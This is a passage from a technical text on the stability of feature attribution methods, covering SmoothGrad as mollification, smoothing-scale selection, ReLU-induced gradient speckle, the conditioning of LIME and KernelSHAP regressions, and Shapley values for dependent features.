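According to *Regularization of linear and nonlinear ill-posed problems by mollification* (2020), smoothing works because high-frequency components usually cause the instability, and averaging removes them. Averaging $\sin(kx)$ multiplies it by exactly $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. Differentiation multiplies the wave's height by $k$, but for large $k$ the exponential shrinks faster than $k$ grows. The combined factor $k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$ is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$ and never exceeds $0.61/\sigma$. The smoothing scale $\sigma$ therefore acts much like the step $h$ of a difference quotient. A larger value magnifies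 errors less, but it also blurs real changes in the slope.

### SmoothGrad and the smoothed model

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at $n$ noisy copies of the input $x$ and leaves the network itself unchanged.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, show that this procedure is mollification. Averaging and differentiation can change places, so the average of the gradients around $x$ is the gradient of the averaged function:

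$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla f_\sigma(x).$$

The average is an integral over every input dimension, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. A grid over that many dimensions is impractical, and random sampling is almost the only practical way to estimate the integral. If the samples come from the Gaussian window, the estimate is the mean of the gradients at the sampled points, which is SmoothGrad. Zhou and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased and converges to $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$ as the number of samples $n$ grows.

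SmoothGrad thus estimates a definite quantity, the exact gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ at $x$. Sarpong and Commey add that this holds only if the gradients keep their signs until they are averaged. Suppose a feature contributes only a ripple, $0.01\sin(100x)$. Its gradient, $\cos(100x)$, averages to almost zero over many ripples, as it should. The absolute value of the gradient averages to $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so a program that takes absolute values first would report a substantial effect. Sarpong and Commey also point out that SmoothGrad scores typically don't add up to the model's output, so the method lacks the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

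The same idea works on the network's weights. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) introduced NoiseGrad, which multiplies every weight by random noise with mean 1, computes the attribution for each perturbed network and averages the results. FusionGrad perturbs both the weights and the input. Zhou and colleagues show that both methods are also mollifications, NoiseGrad over the model's parameters and FusionGrad over the parameters and the input. Both methods estimate the average behaviour of a family of similar networks rather than one network's trend around $x$.

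Bykov and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. They measured instability as the largest change in the attribution when the image changes slightly. Instability fell from 0.076 for the plain gradient to 0.059 for SmoothGrad, 0.022 for NoiseGrad and 0.015 for FusionGrad, about a fifth of the plain gradient's value. The faithfulness score rose only from 0.34 to 0.37, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 for each method, so this test gives little sign that smoothing made the attributions more or less faithful.

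### How much stability smoothing adds

A model is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. The length of its gradient is then at most $L$, but the gradient's direction can still reverse at a kink, and smoothing limits how quickly the direction can change as the input changes.

Let $u$ be a unit vector that picks out one component of the gradient, and $v$ a unit vector for the direction in which the input moves. Moving $x$ has the same effect as shifting the Gaussian window, and differentiating the window's density gives

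$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\big(u \cdot \nabla f_\sigma(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(u \cdot \nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big)\,\frac{v \cdot \varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The first factor inside the average is at most $L$ in size. The quantity $v \cdot \varepsilon$ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Together these give

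$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(x')\| \le \frac{L\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The underlying lemma is classical. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves it for a function bounded by 1 with $\sigma = 1$, and *GREAT Score* (2023) states it for general $\sigma$. The limit does not depend on the number of features, so it is the same for a photograph as for a loan application.

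The constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ cannot be smaller, because for $f(x) = L|x|$ the smoothed gradient changes at exactly the rate $L\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, about $0.80L/\sigma$, at $x = 0$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound of $0.5L/\sigma$, which this example disproves, although its dependence on $L$ and $\sigma$ is correct.

For the lender's $\min(u, v)$ model, $L = 1$. The two applicants on either side of the kink differ by 0.002 in their income sub-score, and their plain gradients differ by 1.41. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the smoothed gradients can differ by at most 0.032, and they actually differ by 0.016.

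The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is often unknown. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives an alternative bound of $2F/\sigma^2$ for a model whose output never exceeds $F$ in size. For a class probability, $F$ is 1. The bound grows with $1/\sigma^2$, so it can be very loose at small smoothing scales.

### The rippled line and the price of sampling

The rippled line of the previous section has the gradient $1 + \cos(100x)$, which varies between 0 and 2. With $\sigma = 0.03$, smoothing multiplies the ripple in the gradient by $e^{-(100 \times 0.03)^2/2} = e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011. The smoothed gradient therefore stays between 0.989 and 1.011, close to the trend's slope of 1.

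SmoothGrad only estimates this smoothed gradient. Each sampled gradient can still lie anywhere between 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the mean of 50 samples has a standard error of $0.71/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.1, which is nine times the ripple that remains after smoothing. Reducing the sampling error to the size of that ripple takes about 4,000 samples. A wider window does not reduce the sampling error, because the samples already cover several ripples and vary as much as they can.

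Smoothing has therefore turned most of the variation between inputs into estimation noise. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. On the rippled line, it even makes the estimates at 0 and 0.0314 differ more. These inputs lie half a ripple apart, so the same noise vectors produce opposite errors, and if one estimate is 1.1, the other is 0.9.

*SmoothGrad* reports little visible change in its saliency maps beyond 50 samples. That is a reasonable standard for a picture, because viewers see whole regions and hardly notice an error in a single pixel. But in a table that ranks ten features of a loan application, two features whose true scores differ by 5 percent could easily swap ranks between runs.

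### What the smoothed gradient leaves out

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad would give the exact gradient of $f_\sigma$, which generally differs from the gradient of $f$. At $x = 0$, the rippled line has a slope of 2 and the smoothed line has a slope of 1.011. The smoothed slope is within about 1 percent of the trend but only about half the exact slope of the rippled line, and more samples won't reduce that second error.

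Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study this trade-off. They define stability by how much the saliency map changes when one training example changes and the network is retrained. Their upper limit on this change falls as $\sigma$ rises, while their upper limit on the distance between the smoothed and plain gradients grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. They also trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the maps for the same test image. Smoothing made the two networks' maps more alike but moved them away from the plain gradients.

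Because of the factor $\sqrt{d}$, noise of 0.1 per pixel value adds up to a distance of about 39 in a photograph with 150,528 values, so smoothing averages over points quite far from the image. These limits describe the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. Ye and Farnia suggest accepting less stability when debugging a misclassification, where the network's exact behaviour matters, and more bias when using a network to learn about the phenomenon it models.

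Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, deny that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand its result in a Taylor series around $x$. In one dimension the series is

$$f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

They look for a term that corresponds to smoothing, find none, and conclude that SmoothGrad adds higher-order derivatives to the gradient instead.

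The series is right, but the conclusion does not follow. On the rippled line with $\sigma = 0.03$, the series multiplies the ripple $\cos(100x)$ by

$$1 - 4.5 + 10.1 - 15.2 + 17.1 - \dots = e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011 .$$

Seo and colleagues have written out the Taylor series of the Gaussian average, so their result and the mollification result describe the same quantity. No single term of the series does any smoothing, and the first few alone would make the ripple several times larger, but the whole sum shrinks it by 99 percent. Seo and colleagues are correct in the narrower sense that SmoothGrad leaves the network's own gradient as rough as before.

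The expansion by Seo and colleagues also assumes that the model has many derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. Away from the kink, the $\min$ model's higher derivatives are all zero, so according to the series, SmoothGrad should return the plain gradient, $(1, 0)$ for the first applicant. It actually returns about $(0.506, 0.494)$, because nearly half of the noisy copies land on the other side of the kink. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but that does not make a given network smooth. A smooth function whose outputs stay very close to those of the $\min$ model must have very large higher derivatives near the kink, so a short series is useless there.

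### Smoothing without sampling

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, smooth the network's components instead of its inputs. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 where its input $t$ passes zero. Their method, β-smoothing, computes the explanation on a copy of the network in which every ReLU becomes a softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta t}\big).$$

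The slope of the softplus is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta t})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 10$, the slope is 0.27 at $t = -0.1$ and 0.73 at $t = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the transition wider, and as $\beta$ grows the function approaches ReLU.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad give the same gradient for a network with a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. The ReLU's gradient is $w$ when $w \cdot x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Averaging it over noisy inputs gives $w$ times the probability that the noisy value is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve very close to a Gaussian, that probability is exactly the slope of a softplus. For a weight vector of length 1, the matching smoothing scale is about $1.74/\beta$.

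In deeper networks the equality fails, because input noise affects all the units together, while β-smoothing softens each one separately. Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the maps look similar and that both methods make explanations harder to manipulate. β-smoothing has a practical advantage because it needs one pass through the network instead of SmoothGrad's 10 to 50 and has no estimation noise. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a related softening of the network's on-off decisions for the same reason. Both approaches still have the bias, since the softened network is not the one that made the prediction.

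### Choosing the smoothing scale

*SmoothGrad* recommends a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the difference between the image's largest and smallest pixel values, but says the ideal value depends on the input. The range comes from judging maps by eye, because there was no correct map to compare them with.

The range may often be too wide. Bykov and colleagues found that noise at this level lowers a network's accuracy significantly, so some of the averaged gradients come from images that the network no longer recognises. They suspect this is partly why SmoothGrad works, because it collects gradients from the decision boundary, where the output changes fastest. If so, the map describes the boundary as much as the surroundings of the image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also gives many pixels impossible values. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\sigma = 0.2$, a mid-grey pixel leaves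 the valid range in about 1 percent of samples, and a black pixel does so in half of them. *AdaptGrad* adapts $\sigma$ to reduce this.

The choice of $\sigma$ matters because different scales can give contradictory maps. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows this for a ResNet-50 and explains it in terms of filters. The gradient amplifies high frequencies and the averaging removes them, which gives the factor $k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$ again, so each $\sigma$ passes a band of frequencies in between and hides the rest. The paper applies the same reasoning to a variant that averages squared gradients, but it is less convincing there because squares cannot cancel. On the rippled line, for example, the squared gradient averages about 1.5 over any wide window, while the straight line would give 1.

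They propose using the $\sigma$ whose band best matches the network's spectrum. This spares users an arbitrary choice, but they say that "best" here means giving the most information about the network, whether or not a person would find that information relevant.

In inverse-problem theory, Morozov's discrepancy principle, as *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) describes it, is to regularize as strongly as possible while the solution still reproduces the data to within the known noise. A closer fit would only reproduce the noise. Some knowledge of the noise level is essential, because a theorem by Bakushinskii, cited by Bednarski and Roith, shows that any rule that uses the data but not their noise level must fail to converge for some ill-posed problems. Picking $\sigma$ because the map looks clean is such a rule, though the theorem applies to a finite network only by analogy.

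This principle from inverse-problem theory could be carried over to attributions, although it is not an established way to choose $\sigma$. The user first sets a tolerance, the largest difference in the model's output that does not matter for their purpose. The user then chooses the largest $\sigma$ for which $f_\sigma$ stays within that tolerance of $f$ throughout the region of interest. Checking a single input is not enough, because on the rippled line $f_\sigma(0)$ equals $f(0)$ for every $\sigma$.

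For the $\min$ model, smoothing lowers the score most at the kink, by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. At the scale used so far, 0.05, that is 2.8 percentage points. A lender who tolerates a drop of at most one point could use $\sigma$ up to 0.018. At that value, the first applicant's attribution is about $(0.516, 0.484)$ and the second's is its mirror image. These attributions are nearly as stable as the earlier ones and much more faithful to the model.

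On the rippled line, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any amount of smoothing, because the ripple is no larger than 0.01. A tolerance of 0.001 allows a $\sigma$ of only 0.0046, and the gradient still swings between 0.1 and 1.9. If such small differences in output matter, the ripples matter too, and the attribution should show them.

A suitable smoothing scale $\sigma$ may not exist. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *On existence of a variational regularization parameter under Morozov's discrepancy principle* that in nonlinear problems the misfit can jump as the regularization changes, and may skip the range the discrepancy principle requires. This is less of a concern here because a network's Gaussian-smoothed output varies continuously with $\sigma$. But the output may leave the tolerance and return to it at a larger scale, so it is safer to increase $\sigma$ from zero and stop at the first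 violation.

The closest published rule is the one Bykov and colleagues use for NoiseGrad. They increase the noise on the weights until accuracy has fallen by 5 percent of the gap between its original value and chance. A network with 90 percent accuracy on ten equally common classes may drop to 86 percent. This also limits the damage to the model's outputs, but they do it because they want noise strong enough to bring the decision boundaries of some perturbed networks close to the input.

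### Does the noise belong to the model?

This leaves open whether the speckle in a plain saliency map is a fault of the gradient method or a property of the network. *SmoothGrad* did not settle the question, and eight years later *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still called the answer uncertain. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) attributes the speckle to "shattered gradients", the rapid variation of gradients in deep networks with units such as ReLU. One way to test that explanation is to change the units and compare the resulting maps.

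Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, did this. They first needed a measure of speckle. They treat the saliency map as an image and compute its power spectrum, $S(\omega)$, which records how much of the map's variation is gradual and how much occurs from one pixel to the next. The expected frequency is the average of this spectrum,

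$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega ,$$

with $S$ scaled to add up to 1. A grainier map has a higher expected frequency.

Their second measure concerns faithfulness. Methods such as SmoothGrad in effect explain a substitute model $\tilde f$, and the explanation gap is the squared difference between the two models' gradients, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx .$$

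The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Since the substitute is usually implicit, they estimate the gap by $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$, the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the method's map. This estimate is crude because two maps that highlight entirely different parts of an image can be equally grainy, in which case $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ would be zero. A large value does show that the method has altered the map, but a small value is only weak evidence that the gap is small.

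For the main experiment, they trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function, which was either ReLU or softplus with one of several $\beta$ values. Unlike in β-smoothing, the softplus networks also used softplus during training, so the smooth function was part of the model that made the predictions. The data were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) at two resolutions. They repeated the training with ten random seeds per dataset and stopped each run at a validation accuracy of 80, 70 or 60 percent, depending on the dataset, to compare networks that performed about equally well.

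On all four datasets the expected frequency rose, on average, as the activation came closer to ReLU. The following figures are for Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000:

| Method | ReLU network: EF | ReLU network: ΔEF | Softplus network (β = 0.9): EF | Softplus network: ΔEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
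| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network is much less grainy than even the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it has no explanation gap. SmoothGrad removes almost nothing from it. The method and the data were the same for both networks, so the extra graininess must come from the ReLU network itself, not from a numerical fault in the gradient.

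Besides ReLU, batch normalisation (a common step that rescales the signals between layers) also made the maps considerably grainier in further tests, while depth had little effect. Transformers, a different type of network, did not follow the prediction at all. A vision transformer with ReLU had an expected frequency of 0.239, and one with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, had 0.248. SmoothGrad barely altered the maps of either.

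Mehrpanah and colleagues report that adding noise to the training images didn't make a noticeable difference to the spectrum either, whereas *SmoothGrad* reported that it makes the maps visibly cleaner. The two results may be compatible, because one comes from looking at maps and the other from measuring their highest frequencies, but nobody seems to have tested both on the same networks.

The speckle belongs to the network, but the network may not need it. The capped networks reached the same accuracy with and without it, which suggests that much of it is unnecessary at that level, but 60 percent is a low standard for Imagenette. Without the cap, after about 200 epochs of training, the smoothest networks were less accurate than the ReLU networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to preventing a network from learning fine detail. They mention that ReLU networks also have better-tested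 starting weights and train more easily, which could also be the reason. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, so it remains unclear how much of the speckle helps the network classify images.

Someone about to train a model can choose a smooth activation and get a stable gradient that describes the actual model, though the model may be less accurate. An auditor who has to explain a ReLU network already in use cannot change the activation. The plain gradient describes that network exactly but changes from one input to the next, and any smoothed version describes a slightly different network.

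## Explanations obtained by solving a linear system

An auditor who can only query a model has no gradients to average, but can use LIME or KernelSHAP, which need only the model's outputs. KernelSHAP is a widely used way of estimating SHAP scores for any model. Both methods fit a linear model to the outputs by solving a system of linear equations. The term "ill-conditioning" applies literally here because the system has a matrix whose condition number can be computed.

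### LIME as a penalized regression

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, set out how LIME explains the classification of an image:

1. A segmentation program divides the image into $d$ patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME flips a coin for each patch and replaces the patches that come up "off" with a reference colour such as black. A list $z$ records each patch as 1 (on) or 0 (off). LIME repeats this for perhaps a thousand altered images.
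3. The model scores every altered image.
4. Each altered image gets a weight $\pi(z) = e^{-k/\tau^2}$, where $k$ is the number of patches that are off. The kernel width $\tau$ determines how quickly the weight falls.
5. LIME finds the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\big(f(z) - w \cdot z\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

The coefficients are the attribution scores. The last term is Tikhonov's penalty again, known to statisticians as a ridge penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the linear system

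$$(Z^\top W Z + \lambda I)\,w = Z^\top W y ,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the lists $z$, the diagonal matrix $W$ holds the weights, and $y$ holds the model's outputs. For tables of data, LIME adds random noise to the features instead of switching patches off, but the equations have the same form.

Suppose that a loan model responds to income at a rate of 1 and ignores savings, so the correct scores are $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that the sampled changes in income and savings each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.99. With equal weights and no penalty, and after division by the number of samples, the system is

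$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.99 in the direction $(1, 1)$, where both features rise together, and 0.01 in the direction $(1, -1)$, where one rises as the other falls. Its condition number is $1.99/0.01 = 199$. Only samples where income and savings diverge can be used to tell which of them matters, and such samples are rare.

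Real models are not exactly linear, so with a finite sample the right-hand side will be slightly off. The last column of the table shows the scores when its first entry is 0.01 too high and its second 0.01 too low:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Condition number | Scores without the error | Scores with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | (1.00, 0.00) | (2.00, −1.00) |
| 0.01 | 100 | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.25, −0.25) |
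| 0.1 | 19 | (0.52, 0.43) | (0.61, 0.34) |
| 1 | 3 | (0.34, 0.33) | (0.35, 0.32) |

Without a penalty, this small error doubles the score for income and makes the score for savings negative. An error of the same size with the signs reversed would give $(0, 1)$, assigning all the credit to savings. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the condition number to $2.09/0.11 = 19$, and the error then moves each score by only 0.09. But the penalty also biases the scores. Even with an exact right-hand side, savings get a score of 0.43 when the model doesn't use them, and more samples won't change that. The penalty favours equal scores for features that move together, so it does little harm when the model uses both. If the correct scores were $(1, 1)$, the same penalty would return $(0.95, 0.95)$.

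Drawing more samples is an alternative to the penalty, but many more are needed when the changes are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, each score's standard error is about seven times what it would be with uncorrelated changes, so the same precision takes about 50 times as many samples. LIME's usual samplers avoid this correlation by changing each feature independently, though this produces applicants who could not exist. A variant called DLIME uses real training cases as its samples instead, so the correlations in those cases remain.

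### Sampling noise in LIME

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) name three sources of variation in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences between inputs. To study sampling and settings, they made artificial data with eight features. A decision tree sorts the cases into six groups, and within each group three features determine the label. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the top three features each time.

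The selected features varied between runs because of estimation noise. LIME also tended to pick the features that the tree uses to sort inputs into groups, even where other features decided the label within a group. In one such case, reducing the spread of the samples to a tenth of its original value let LIME find the three locally important features. Drawing more samples at the original spread would not have helped, because widely spread samples cover several groups and LIME then estimates a different quantity.

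The evidence on differences between inputs is harder to interpret. For a classifier that separates posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92 percent accuracy, LIME chose meaningful words in one post and uninformative words in another. LIME could be at fault, or the classifier may rely on uninformative words. Zhang and colleagues also call LIME's explanations of a model of criminal risk scores trustworthy, because the same features came up in repeated runs and for two defendants. This repetition rules out large estimation noise, but LIME's feature scores could still be biased.

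Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, address random sampling alone. They use a version of LIME that selects a few features with LASSO, a regression that penalizes the absolute sizes of the coefficients. Features enter one at a time, starting with the one whose changes correlate most strongly with the output. S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates at each step and estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample of the same size would reverse their order. If $p$ exceeds a chosen limit $\alpha$, it replaces the $n$ samples with a larger set of

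$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts again. Here $Z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With 1,000 samples, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.20$, the rule asks for $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.842)^2$, or about 3,800.

The test cases included a random forest for breast cancer diagnosis and a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, which LIME treats as 600 features. The Jaccard index measured the overlap between two selections of features as the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 samples each, LIME's top five features for the cancer case had an average index of 0.59, compared with 0.85 for S-LIME. For two sepsis patients, the index was 0.26 and 0.18 for LIME and 1.00 and 0.78 for S-LIME.

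The rule fails when two features are equally important, because $p$ is then close to 0.5, $Z_p$ is close to zero and $n'$ grows without limit. The program therefore caps $n'$, at 10,000 samples for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis. Zhou, Hooker and Wang also caution that a linear model with a few features may not suit the sepsis network, in which case S-LIME reproduces a poor approximation more consistently.

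### When the sample weights vanish

LIME's weights can ruin the conditioning even when the patches switch on and off independently. Weighting the coin flips has the same effect on the average matrix as keeping each patch on with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\tau^2})$. It follows that the matrix has a condition number of $1 + d\,e^{1/\tau^2}$ before the penalty. For an image with 20 patches this gives:

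| Kernel width $\tau$ | Weight with 1 patch off | Weight with 10 patches off | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-70}$ | 178,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | $10^{-18}$ | 1,093 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 22 |

Tan and colleagues give 0.25 as LIME's default width for images and 1 as its default penalty. They argue that the weights are then so small that the penalty dominates the sum and pushes all scores towards zero, and the arithmetic supports this. In a sample of 1,000 images, even the one closest to the original typically has about three patches off and a weight of roughly $10^{-21}$. The matrix $Z^\top W Z$ is therefore negligible compared with a penalty of 1, and the solution is practically $Z^\top W y$. A patch's score is then the weighted sum of the outputs for the images in which it was on. Turning off one more patch divides an image's weight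 by nine million, so the ranking depends on one or two images and mostly reflects which patches happened to be left on in them by the coin flips.

Their experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs and ten random seeds. At the default width, the top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4 between seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples. Equal weights made LIME more stable. Removing the penalty instead helped only a little, because the equations are then nearly singular. At widths of 1 and 5, all three versions were about equally stable, as expected from the condition numbers.

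As a remedy they propose GLIME, which draws samples near the original image instead of giving distant ones tiny weights. The GLIME-Binomial version has the same solution as LIME in the limit of infinite samples, and the paper reports that it is stable with 200 to 400 samples at the default width. This result is suspect because, by the published formula, GLIME-Binomial switches a patch off with a probability of about one in nine million at that width. In 400 samples of a 20-patch image, the chance that any patch is switched off is about 0.1 percent. If the experiment followed the formula, the program almost certainly fitted its linear model to 400 copies of the unaltered photograph. Every patch would then get the same score, making the explanation stable but uninformative. The objection does not apply to wider kernels or to GLIME-Gauss, a version that adds random noise to the image.

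The proof that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs. LIME may need far fewer samples than its bound.

The diagnosis also depends on measuring distance by the number of patches that are off. LIME's public image software uses cosine distance by default, which depends on the angle between the list $z$ and the list with every patch on. At a width of 0.25, an image with half its patches off has a weight of about 0.5, so tiny weights cannot explain unstable results from that software.

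### KernelSHAP and its sampled matrix

KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the same kind of on-off lists, with different weights. For a set $S$ of features that keep their values, Sarpong and Commey give the weight as

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

This weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so KernelSHAP requires the regression to fit the outputs for those two sets exactly, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs. When the regression includes every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

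Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that this full regression is perfectly conditioned. When the total of the scores is fixed, all remaining eigenvalues of the matrix are equal, so the condition number is 1. For lists of the same kind, the formula for LIME's default width gives a condition number of 178 million, and most of the difference comes from the weights.

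But with 20 features there are 1,048,574 sets besides the empty and the full one, so KernelSHAP has to sample, and a sampled matrix can be singular. Suppose there are three features and the sample contains only the sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$. The model's outputs then determine $\phi_1$ and the sum $\phi_2 + \phi_3$, but any division of that sum between features 2 and 3 fits equally well. Sampling has made the scores non-identifiable, although the full problem has a unique solution. *Shapley Values*, a 2025 paper on paired sampling, avoids this in its experiments by selecting only samples with full rank, which determine every score. *RelShap* (2026) mentions adding a ridge penalty when the sampled matrix is ill-conditioned, which makes the answer unique but moves it away from the Shapley values.

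Interactions between features cause estimation noise even when the sample is well-conditioned. If the effects of the features simply add up, any full-rank sample gives the exact answer. Otherwise, no linear model fits all the sets, and the result depends on which sets the program draws.

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) reduce the error by changing only how sets are sampled. A set's leverage score measures how much the regression depends on that set's row of the matrix. They prove that in this regression the score depends only on the set's size. They can therefore sample sets in proportion to their leverage by picking a size uniformly at random and then a random set of that size. With 20 features, their method, Leverage SHAP, draws 11 percent of its sets from sizes 1 and 19, while KernelSHAP draws about 30 percent. On average,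 Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP library. Its accuracy guarantee requires a number of queries that grows roughly as $d \log d$.

Liu and colleagues separate the sampling error into a main part, whose mean square is inversely proportional to the number of queries, and a remainder that includes the risk of a badly conditioned sample. In the versions they analyse, which add a small ridge penalty, the remainder becomes negligible if the number of queries grows as $d \log^4 d$ for KernelSHAP and $d \log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP. The constants are unspecified, so a user with 20 features cannot use the result to decide how many queries to make.

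### Shapley scores for dependent features

Exact Shapley values can also be unstable because $v(S)$ has more than one definition. The marginal version, used so far, fills in the missing features from background cases whether or not the resulting combination makes sense. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. The two agree when the features are independent.

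Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, analyse how both versions respond to a change of model. In one of their examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical measurements of the same quantity, $x_3$ is independent of them, all three have mean zero, and the model is

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3 .$$

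The marginal Shapley values are $(1+\alpha)x_1$, $(1-\alpha)x_2$ and $x_3$. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the first two values are $(1, 1)$ when $\alpha = 0$ and $(2, 0)$ when $\alpha = 1$. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of these two models typically differ by only about 0.014. The conditional Shapley values stay close to $(1, 1)$ for every $\alpha$.

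They prove that, in general, the conditional Shapley values of two models never differ by more than the models' predictions do, when both differences are measured as a root mean square over the data. Marginal Shapley values have no such guarantee when features depend on one another. Under certain strong forms of dependence, the explanation can change arbitrarily many times more than the predictions do.

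This is the same problem as with yearly and monthly income, extended from exact copies to correlated features. The marginal values describe the model correctly, since $f_1$ ignores $x_2$. They are unstable only as a description of how the features relate to the outcome in the data, and conditional values are better for that purpose. But conditional values give credit to a feature that the model never uses, and they are infeasible to compute with many features. This matters in practice when lenders or laboratories retrain their models. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows three perfectly accurate cancer classifiers whose top-ranked genes differ.

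Miroshnikov and colleagues recommend scoring groups of dependent features together. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly get a score of about 2 whatever $\alpha$ is. If the groups are independent of one another, marginal and conditional group scores are equal, so the marginal scores become stable too. However, group scores don't show how the credit is divided within a group.

### Influence functions and damping

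Influence functions assign scores to training examples instead of input features. They estimate how a prediction would change if one example had counted for slightly more or less in training. Training ideally ends at parameters $\theta$ where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Giving example $i$ a little extra weight disturbs this balance by an amount proportional to its own gradient, $g_i$, and the parameters have to move to restore it. How far they move depends on the loss's second-derivative matrix $H$, known as the Hessian. *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (2025) gives the resulting formula, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning:

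$$\text{influence of } i = -\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i ,$$

where $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the prediction under study. Negative values mean that the example helps.

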